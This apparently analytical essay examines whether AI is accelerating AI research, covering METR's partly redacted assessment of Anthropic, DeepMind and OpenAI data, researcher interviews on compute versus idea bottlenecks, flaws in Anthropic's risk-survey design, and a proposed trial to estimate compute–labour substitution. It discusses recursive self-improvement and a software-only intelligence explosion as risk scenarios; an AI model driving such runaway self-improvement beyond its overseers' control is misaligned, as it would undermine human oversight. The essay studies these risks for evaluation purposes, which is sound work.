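METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that some of them rested on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

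Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. This defence suggests that particular methods matter, because a rival would learn little from being told to buy more chips. But a company might also want to hide how it divides its compute between experiments, training and AI agents.

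Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, since OpenAI and Google have published more detailed figures on how their staff use AI. The redactions do leave out a lot. Outsiders know Anthropic's estimated acceleration to two digits but not whether its experiment compute doubled or grew tenfold.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. After comparing the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These facts make the doubling more credible. They provide less support for the 80% figure, which even people with full access to the data find hard to estimate.

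Some of the missing information may become public. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received broad access to Anthropic's internal systems in October under a separate arrangement. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic has also proposed that AI companies track how much compute they devote to AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If these figures went back to 2024 and separated experiments from training runs, they would show which rows of the table are plausible.

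### Progress at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind looked for a similar speed-up in its own work and found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. The Russian technology site iXBT describes this result, from the safety report for DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind tracks its models with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

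The newer rate is still about 1.3 times the older one, which is the low figure METR would accept for Anthropic. About six months of data can easily be too little to confirm an increase of that size. DeepMind's result is therefore consistent with either a modest acceleration or none, though a doubling like Anthropic's looks unlikely if the two indexes respond to progress in similar ways.

The two assessments also explain their newest models differently. Argon scored above DeepMind's trend, and DeepMind credits greater investment and computing power rather than help from AI. METR rejects training compute as the explanation for Anthropic. DeepMind based its judgement about its research on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists, so it isn't a precise measurement either.

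DeepMind may have gained less because it delegates less to AI. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff left only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People there still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs fail. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work under human supervision, according to Engadget. These percentages measure different things, and two companies are too few to show that greater use of AI causes faster progress. Anthropic may also have increased its compute more quickly.

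On 30 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account, attributing the faster pace of model development to advances in AI self-improvement, as Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports. Google had released several new models since the October report, so its position may have changed. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of how much of the faster pace came from AI, and he also named Google's computing infrastructure as one of its advantages.

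A better sign may be which resource teams ask for. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote in a post that the process speeds up when a team training models asks for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips. Argon runs on chips too, so such a request would mean that the team expects more progress from AI labour than from more experiments on the same hardware. If many teams made that choice, it would be evidence that experiment compute wasn't their main limit, but a single post doesn't show how often they do.

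It is equally hard to separate the effects of labour and compute at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that OpenAI noted the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent Codex and greater availability of compute. If agents had been the only change, the rise would show that researchers had previously lacked the time to prepare experiments. But more compute was also available, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents.

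OpenAI's agents are getting better at research, though unevenly. Their estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They also use more and more compute. The median researcher's daily use of AI would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month.

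### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of progress once is easier than keeping it doubled. Suppose software was improving 3.5-fold a year and progress follows Whitfill and Wu's growth equation with φ = 0.5, meaning that ideas get harder to find. If a single increase in research effort made progress 2.8 times as fast, and effort then grew at its old rate, the pace would fall to about 1.5 times its old level after one year and about 1.2 times after two.

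To keep software progress at 2.8 times its old pace, research effort would have to keep growing 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. If Anthropic's grew at a similar rate before the speed-up, it would now have to grow about 26-fold a year (3.2 to the power of 2.8). Hiring could not provide that. Better AI models might, since each new model can do more research and each efficiency improvement adds to the supply of AI labour. But AI labour would have to grow extremely fast if experiment compute didn't.

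*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced in July in METR's *Notes*, examines whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. AI can speed up research even if the feedback is too weak for that. If Anthropic's 2026 gain came mainly from giving every researcher good agents for the first time, the pace should fall back as ideas get harder to find, but if each new model adds more research labour than the last, the pace could stay high or keep rising.

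The evidence is too recent to separate these cases. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over the past year, and staff reported twice as much uplift from the newest internal model as from Mythos 5. Both changes are in the direction that feedback would produce. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and expects Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than earlier ones. Many of the remaining tasks involve judgement, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

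Discoveries outside AI companies could provide a check that doesn't rely on Anthropic's index. In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. They published their note before Anthropic had finished training two of the three unreleased models in METR's assessment, so it could not capture the effect of those two. Discoveries in algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, but many take little compute to test, so even a clear rise in their number might be weak evidence about progress that depends on large training experiments.

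## What researchers say limits their work

Researchers inside AI labs see which projects stall and why, so their accounts could fill gaps left by the published figures. METR heard such accounts from Anthropic's staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public testimony is older or less specific, and researchers' answers depend heavily on what they are asked.

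### A limit that moved

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop leading language models. All eight said that engineering and debugging took a lot of time. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this took much less time. One said that a poor choice of topic at the start can spoil all the later work.

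The answers also varied with the size of people's experiments. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved in large ones found it a serious challenge. One of the latter painstakingly kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs.

Writing code has since become much easier. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code as they did before AI, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering for two research papers almost alone. Two of Owen's participants had expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within five years. Agents could do this after about two years, at least for experiments of modest size. Another participant had called a productivity gain of 20–50% over the same five years an extremely optimistic upper bound.

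Suppose a researcher spends six weeks of a ten-week project writing and fixing code, two waiting for experiments to run and two deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 4.75 weeks, and waiting and deciding each take up 42% of the time instead of 20%. If asked what mainly limits their work, the researcher would truthfully have said code in 2024 and would now say compute or ideas, although neither has become scarcer.

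The value of each input changes too. If doubling the number of chips would halve the waiting time, it would have made the original project 11% faster, but it would make the new one 27% faster. The first eightfold gain in coding speed more than doubled the project's pace, while a second would add only 16%. So if coding was the former limit, AI research did resemble software development for a while, and coding tools did speed it up. But that speed-up is a poor guide to how much the next increase in labour will help.

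Labs could have hired more programmers, which is one reason to doubt that code was ever the main limit. But programmers are an imperfect substitute for a faster researcher. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that a growing staff can slow a project down, because people have to divide up the work and review each other's code. A coding tool avoids some of this extra work by speeding up the person who had the idea. However, one of Owen's participants thought that researchers need to write new code themselves to understand their results, so relying on a tool may weaken that understanding.

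The extra code may also be worth less than its volume suggests. Kwa says Anthropic's researchers may produce some of it because they enjoy working with AI, even though it adds nothing to the research.

### Two cases for scarce ideas

The best-known claim that ideas have become the scarce input comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He divides recent AI history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now returning to research, with much bigger computers.

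Sutskever sees two main bottlenecks: having ideas and bringing them to life, which takes compute and engineering. He says people in the 1990s had good ideas but could test them only in demonstrations too small to convince anyone, while today's computers are large enough to prove most ideas. He points out that AlexNet used two graphics chips and that no single experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017. He thinks about two of today's chips could match those 64.

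He attributes the shortage to scaling, which gave companies a low-risk way to invest. A company that bought more data and compute could be confident of getting a better model, while research into new approaches might produce nothing, so every company pursued the same approach. If he is right, the field lacks variety more than it lacks people, and a lab would gain little by doubling its staff if they all worked on the same agenda.

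Patel objected that the Transformer became important only after people had tested it at increasing scales. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that larger companies have less left for research than their budgets suggest because they also spend money on serving users, sales staff and product features. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that OpenAI has to divide this among many more projects.

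That explains why SSI might have enough compute to test one unusual idea, but not how it would choose among 50. His examples are all successes. Barnett's catalogue of innovations supports his point about the Transformer, but it also includes only successes.

Sutskever believes the field lacks a way to make models generalise as well as people do. He said he had opinions about how to achieve this but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge whether his ideas need much compute. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements, but thinks something important will still be missing. His claim is therefore about discovering a new approach, and he agrees that compute is one of the main things that set companies apart within the existing one.

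In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that coding assistants are making research much easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks that agents improve one measure at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.

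Sutskever thinks the field needs new ideas, whereas Lambert thinks it needs people who can combine existing ones. More agents wouldn't easily supply either. Lambert also expects diminishing returns from compute, because losses and repetition grow as a lab adds compute and agents to a problem. This corresponds to a low λ, the exponent for research effort in the growth equation Whitfill and Wu use, and it would slow progress even if labour could replace compute perfectly. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Repeated doublings of the pace at Anthropic would refute that forecast, but a single doubling doesn't.

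### Five estimates for 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, each with the employee's skills but working 30 times as fast. The copies would run on their own chips, and compute for training and experiments would keep growing as usual. The interviewees then estimated how long a given amount of normal progress would take.

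The table gives each person's estimate for the shortest period they considered. The last two columns convert it into a speed-up of software progress and a value of ρ. The conversion assumes that training compute provides half of normal progress and doesn't speed up, that α = 0.5, and that the copies never duplicate each other's work.

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed with AI copies | Overall pace | Software pace | Implied ρ |
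|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | × 1.5 | × 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | × 3.3 | × 5.7 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | × 20 | × 39 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | × 10 | × 19 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | × 3 | × 5 | −0.4 |

These five answers cover a wider range than the published dispute, in which Tom Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and the manufacturing estimate that Erdil and Barnett borrow implies about −0.43. Most of the interviewees agreed that compute would be the main bottleneck, but they could still differ more than tenfold on how fast progress would be.

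They also disagreed about whether progress would later slow down or speed up. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months but the next seven years' worth to take about three years, as if the gains available without more compute would soon run out. Researcher 5 expected progress to speed up, with the first three years' worth taking a year and the next seven years' worth taking at most one more year.

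Much of the disagreement is about the size of useful experiments. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast, and Researcher 4 thought it would speed things up "massively". Researcher 1 expected a gain of 5%, and Researcher 5 expected 15–20%. One interviewee cautioned that training on human feedback improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A participant in Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) similarly described new training methods that never worked on small models but work on large ones.

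The interviews provide little evidence about what limited labs in 2024. Almost anyone would expect a lab with 900 times as much labour to run short of something else. The interviewer also opened by expressing curiosity about bottlenecks, which invites people to name some. Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

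### Which shortages people notice

Researchers at AI labs may overstate how much compute limits their work, because a shortage of chips is easier to notice than a lack of ideas or colleagues. Labs ration chips, so researchers know they are short when a job waits in a queue or a manager refuses a request. They have no similar way to notice an idea that no one had, or a flaw in the plan that another colleague would have spotted.

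A researcher also judges how chips affect her own work, which can differ from how they affect the lab as a whole. With twice the compute, her team could test twice as many of its ideas and might make a discovery before another team does. If the other team would have made the same discovery a month later, the lab gains less than she does. Extra colleagues can also help her more than they help the lab, but researchers compete for chips every day and for new colleagues only occasionally.

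*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the more than 500 participants in the largest survey on this question expressed more concern about talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between universities and companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran the survey, *Compute Survey 2022*, in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

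Answers to other questions in the same survey, summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gave compute a larger role. Asked why they had revised their projects, over three quarters of researchers cited problems getting enough compute. Asked what had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, 59% chose compute, but only 40% expected it to be the main driver over the next ten, and more chose algorithms. CSET warned that researchers may overrate their own contribution.

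These answers are compatible because the questions differ. The question about what mainly drove past progress is about compute's total contribution, not what more compute would add. Compute could have driven most of the progress of the 2010s and still have been plentiful by the end of the decade. Asking whether researchers revised projects for lack of compute comes closer to measuring the effect of an extra chip, but the answers don't show whether the revised projects were worse. Frontier models and their budgets have also grown so much since 2022 that the percentages are mainly useful as a warning that a question's wording affects the answers.

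Founders have further reasons to favour one answer. Sutskever's company has far less money than OpenAI, so it benefits if investors and recruits believe that good ideas matter more than the largest cluster. Labs that export controls have cut off from chips have the opposite incentive, because a shortage excuses falling behind and supports a request for more chips. Tang Jie, who runs one such lab, Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap between China and the United States is growing, and he may well be right despite this incentive.

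Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, so Sutskever's admission that compute helps a great deal in building the best system is more informative than his claim that SSI has enough compute.

Researchers' interest in the answer needn't be financial. One of Forethought's interviewees was glad that others also expected compute to be a bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying". Someone who fears an outcome may be too quick to accept a reason why it won't happen. The comment also shows that this person had heard what others thought, though perhaps only after answering.

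### A staff survey and its flaws

Even disinterested people can give misleading answers to a poor survey, as METR's criticism of Anthropic in May 2026 shows. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

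The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw no chance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the result is consistent with any level of risk from 0% to 50%.

The survey's wording also suggested a particular answer. Employees could see from the title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem, but thought it could lead people to understate the model's abilities.

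Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic checked for misunderstandings in only one direction, since nobody asked the other 11, some of whom may also have misread the question. One of the five never answered the question directly, and according to METR's summary of its original review, Anthropic miscounted the missing response as negative.

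The sample would have been too small even without these flaws. If one employee in ten believed the model met the threshold, 15 randomly chosen employees would all say no about a fifth of the time. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

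Anthropic's survey was about replacing a researcher, but a survey about what limits research could easily repeat its mistakes. If the only options were "compute", "talent" and "data", someone who found compute slightly scarcer than the others would give the same answer as someone who thought nothing else mattered. People are also poor judges of their own speed, as METR found in its trial with experienced developers, so a question about limits shouldn't depend on their general impression of how fast they work.

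### Asking about a tenth of the compute

Researchers may each interpret the question "Which input is most important?" differently. A better question is "How much slower would you go with a tenth of the compute, or a tenth of the colleagues?", because it specifies the change and compares both inputs in the same units.

Researchers' estimates of their pace with a tenth of the compute, and with a tenth of the labour, are more useful alongside a third estimate, for a tenth of both. If σ is 1 and each estimate is a fraction of the current pace, the third equals the product of the other two. If compute and labour are complements, losing both slows work less than that product implies, because a team short of chips already has little use for all its people. If they are substitutes, losing both slows work more, because neither can make up for the loss of the other.

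Suppose a researcher expects to work at 15% of the normal pace with a tenth of the compute, at 30% with a tenth of the colleagues and at 10% with a tenth of both. Multiplying the first two answers gives 4.5%, well below 10%, so this person regards compute and colleagues as complements. The answers imply a ρ of about −0.75 in the CES formula. If the first two answers were 40% and 50%, their product would be 20%, above 10%, and the inputs would be substitutes.

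In OpenAI's survey, researchers said how much compute or headcount they would trade for their coding agents, which is close to saying what limits their work. The median answers were 30% and 40%, but cuts of that size reveal almost nothing about σ. With α = 0.5, losing 30% of compute reduces the pace of research to 83% of normal if ρ is −0.4 and to 84% if ρ is 0.5. Losing 90% reduces it to 24% if ρ is −0.4 and to 43% if ρ is 0.5, a difference that people might notice.

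The question has to specify how long the cut lasts. In the first month, a team with a tenth of its chips would mostly cancel experiments. After two years, it might have learned to work with smaller experiments, as DeepSeek's engineers learned to get more out of slower chips. The question should also specify which colleagues stay. If a lab expects to lose much less by keeping the best tenth of its staff than by keeping a random tenth, it depends more on judgement than on the number of people who can write code.

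The answer also depends on whether one team or the whole lab loses its compute. A single team could still learn from other teams' experiments, so its answer would understate how important compute is to the lab.

Even when a question is clear, people may have to imagine a workplace they don't know in order to answer it. A comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly criticizes questions about the share of work that AI does, because they ignore that AI also changes what work a company takes on. A lab cut to a tenth of its compute would also choose different projects, and its researchers may not foresee which. People who have moved from a large lab to a university or a small start-up have experienced something close to such a cut, so their answers would be more informative than those of colleagues who stayed.

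## Experiments and measurements that could decide between the two views

A lab could cut some teams' compute and see what happens, instead of asking researchers to imagine working with less. Ho and Whitfill called for such experiments in 2025 because they thought theory and statistics on existing data had little more to offer. They suggested giving researchers random compute budgets, and training large models with methods from small runs to see how often the methods still work. They also wanted controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data, since studies of published papers can't change the data while holding the algorithm fixed. They conceded that a test at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

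Whitfill and Wu ended *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* in August 2025 with a plan to run randomised trials to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which both helped write, still only proposes such a trial. It suggests that labs give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, but warns that this is expensive. Nobody seems to have published a trial that varies both labour and compute.

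Cunningham and colleagues propose two cheaper versions. One uses AI labour in place of people. The other is a survey of managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. The survey could show which input managers value more, but it would reveal little about σ, because doubling one input has almost the same effect across a wide range of σ values.

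### The nearest thing to a trial

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came closest to a trial of this kind. They set eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip for each attempt. The participants, 24 experts and 20 AI models, only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so differences in performance came mostly from judgement. The best expert attempts used 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed to match them (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

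Better judgement therefore replaced some compute, at least on a single chip. Another result suggests that the two also complement each other. After 30 hours, 43% of runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still improved their solution, compared with 21% of runs by the older model GPT-5, so the stronger model made better use of the last ten hours. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave everybody the same budget and didn't test the solutions on larger models. A trial that could decide between the two views would need to vary the budget and include that test.

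There is also a precedent for varying the strength of AI assistance in a trial. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports a trial in which professionals worked with randomly assigned models that differed in training compute. Each year of progress in the leading models cut the time for a task by about 8%. The trial did not vary the compute available for experiments.

### A trial with four cells

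The organisers start with one training problem, such as finding the recipe that gives a language model the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute. They recruit teams of similar skill and randomly give each team either 40 or 400 H100-hours for experiments and, independently, either a weak or a strong AI assistant. The assistants run on separate chips, so heavy use of an assistant doesn't reduce the number of experiments. Giving every team an assistant should also prevent the problem METR had with developers who refused to work without AI.

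After a fixed period, each team submits one recipe. The organisers test each recipe in a run of 4,000 H100-hours, ten times the larger budget, and work out how much compute the standard recipe would need to get the same result. A team's output is the number of times its recipe halves the compute needed.

This last step matters because small tests can easily turn up changes that help only small models, and would miss changes that help only large ones. Forecasts can also depend heavily on whether small-scale results hold at larger scales. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured growth in AI judgement into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway progress from better judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on one chip.

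The table shows what the CES formula predicts if the strong assistant provides ten times as much research labour as the weak one. The compute-bound case has α = 0.9 and the idea-bound case has α = 0.1, both with σ = 0.71. The balanced cases have α = 0.5.

| Compute | AI assistance | Compute-bound | Idea-bound | Balanced, σ = 0.71 | Balanced, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
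| High | Weak | 7.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Low | Strong | 1.2 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| High | Strong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cell with low compute and strong assistance is the most informative. Its teams should do barely better than those with weak assistance if research is compute-bound, but about seven times better if it is idea-bound. It also comes closest to the conditions of a software-only intelligence explosion. The cell with high compute and weak assistance shows whether more compute helps by itself. If more compute and stronger assistance don't help much separately but do together, the teams need compute and labour in nearly fixed proportion. If they don't help much even together, something else is holding the teams back, such as a lack of time.

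### How the interaction reveals σ

In the balanced cases, extra compute and extra labour help equally, so comparing those two cells says nothing about σ. The interaction term does. It measures whether the two changes together achieve more than their separate effects would suggest:

interaction = ln[(output with both × output with neither) / (output with compute only × output with assistance only)]

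This follows the same logic as the survey question about working with a tenth of each input. The interaction is zero if σ is 1, positive if σ is below 1 (the inputs are complements) and negative if σ is above 1 (they are substitutes). The balanced case gives ln(10/2.45²), or about 0.51, when σ = 0.71, and about −0.63 when σ = 2. Duplicated work between people or agents brings the interaction closer to zero but doesn't change its sign.

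A poorly chosen problem could reverse the sign of the result. If the standard recipe is already close to the best possible one, the best-equipped teams soon run out of improvements, and the inputs look like substitutes even if they aren't. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. The organisers should also fix the measure of success in advance, because different measures can give very different rates of progress. In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, the compute that the best models save relative to experts has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but the models' final scores relative to experts have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

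To turn the interaction into a value for σ, the organisers must know how much labour the strong assistant adds. A calculation by METR, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, suggests that a researcher who produces eight times as much code is about 2.83 times as productive. Unlike the σ that the trial is meant to find, the σ in this title describes how easily coding can replace a researcher's other work. If the strong assistant multiplies labour by 2.83 instead of ten, the interaction in the balanced case with σ = 0.71 falls from 0.51 to 0.23, which is much harder to detect.

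### Sample size, duration and cost

Suppose that teams in the same cell typically differ by a factor of two in output. About four teams per cell would be enough to tell the compute-bound case from the idea-bound one. Estimating σ would take far more teams. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.51, the trial would need about 60 teams per cell, or 240 altogether. It would need about 1,000 teams to distinguish a σ of 0.71 from one of 0.83, or to detect any interaction if the strong assistant adds only 2.83 times the labour.

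Jaffe and Sherburn paid about $9,100 per expert attempt, including chips and AI use. At that price, 240 one-person teams would cost $2.2 million, and the large test runs would add $2.4 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A leading lab could easily afford this. But testing all 240 recipes in runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's would cost about $1.3 billion. The organisers could instead test a few randomly chosen recipes from each cell, but the results would be less precise.

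Using AI systems as the researchers would make the trial far cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282, so a thousand attempts would cost less than $300,000, excluding the large test runs. The organisers could also compare a very old model with a new one, since a wider gap in labour would make the interaction easier to detect. The result would apply to AI labour, which is the kind that matters in a software-only explosion, but it might not apply to people or to larger projects, where agents may be a poor substitute for human teams. METR has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents.

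More attempts at one problem can't show whether the result holds for others. In *TasteVal*, the amount of compute a given model saves often varies by orders of magnitude between problems, which causes most of the uncertainty in its average saving. Organisers with a fixed budget should therefore use several problems, even if that leaves fewer teams for each.

The length of the trial is also a compromise. One chip takes almost 17 days to supply 400 hours of compute, while ten chips take less than two. Using one chip lets a team learn from each result before it plans the next experiment, so the organisers have to decide whether "more compute" means more time or more chips. Teams with little compute also need time to learn to work with small experiments. But AI models improve so quickly that after a year the "strong" assistant would be weaker than the ones people use at home. Two or three months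 seems sensible, although the result might then understate how well labour can replace compute in the long run.

### Figures that labs could publish

Records that labs already hold would help, even without new experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider it fairly easy for companies to track their number of researchers, how they divide their compute between activities, and compute's share of research spending. Because some of this is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. However, totals would hide differences between labs that could help separate the two views.

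Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from models that had gained about 16 points, which is only 9% per point and probably an overestimate. This threshold is based on the assumption that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year. If effort has instead grown ninefold a year for the same gain in efficiency, the threshold is about 31%. Labs could show how fast effort has grown by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents.

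Experiment compute per researcher over time would be one of the simplest figures to publish. If research is compute-bound, software progress should speed up when this figure rises quickly, whereas if research is idea-bound, the figure could double with little effect. Both views predict that it will rise as chips get cheaper, so it is useful only alongside a measure of progress. AI agents can also distort the figure, because if a lab counts the chips they use as experiment compute, a rise in AI labour will look like a rise in experiments. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. METR may have seen such figures at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

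A lab's internal price of compute is what a team has to give up, in money or staff, for one more chip-hour. If research is compute-bound, teams should be willing to pay well above the rental price, and if it is idea-bound, they should often leave part of their allowance unused. This price is unusually sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If labour grows tenfold on the same chips, the CES formula implies that a chip-hour becomes 25 times as valuable relative to an hour of labour when σ is 0.71, ten times when σ is 1 and about three times when σ is 2. These differences are much larger than the differences in the pace of progress, and observing them doesn't require measuring that pace.

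Better price data would also improve the existing estimates. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, their estimate of σ based on raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the critical value of 1. The main confounder is customer demand, because a lab that can earn a lot by selling access to its models will charge its researchers a high price for chips even if extra experiments would achieve little.

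Labs could also record every proposed idea, whether anyone tested it and whether the lab adopted it. A backlog of untested ideas shows little by itself, but a lab could test a random sample of them. If these work about as often as the ideas its researchers chose to test, compute is limiting the lab, because more of it would bring more improvements. If they almost never work, the researchers were already choosing well, and the lab needs better ideas.

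AI agents could make an idea-bound lab look compute-bound by filling the queue with small variations. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 model-submitted solutions, and it classified none as having a component new to the research literature. Researchers may also stop recording ideas they expect their managers to reject, which would make the queue look shorter than it is. A lab may adopt few ideas because it lacks people to combine them, even if many are good.

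Finally, labs could publish how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. For each method, they would report the gain in small models and the predicted and actual gains in a large one. If research is limited by ideas, small tests should mostly rank methods correctly, but if it is limited by compute, the ranking should often change at larger sizes.

Selection can bias this comparison in both directions. Labs give large tests mostly to methods that did well in small ones. Some of these methods did well by luck, which makes transfer look worse than it is. The records also omit methods that small tests wrongly ruled out, which makes transfer look better than it is. A few large tests of randomly chosen methods would correct both errors.

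Past transfer may also be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, so an intelligence explosion would stall without more chips. They also point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for other methods, and past transfer can't show how many they would find.

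### Chip deliveries and cancelled data centres

A lab's compute sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to its research. For example, a new data centre may open months before the lab can hire and train more people. If research is compute-bound, the lab should find and adopt more improvements over the following months. If it is idea-bound, there should be few extra ones. However, labs know roughly when chips will arrive, so they may hire in advance or save large experiments for the new cluster. Part of any increase would then come from the extra staff or the postponed work. Labs may also use the new chips to serve customers or for a final training run rather than for experiments.

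Unexpected delays to new clusters are more useful evidence than deliveries, because the lab has already hired staff to use the missing compute. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Most of those sites would have taken years to build, and a lab can often rent chips elsewhere, so the effect on experiments may be small or very slow to appear. Export controls last longer, but the labs they affect can learn from better-equipped rivals. The best test would be a leading lab unexpectedly losing half of its experiment compute for six months while keeping its staff and AI agents.

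### The training pauses of August and September 2026

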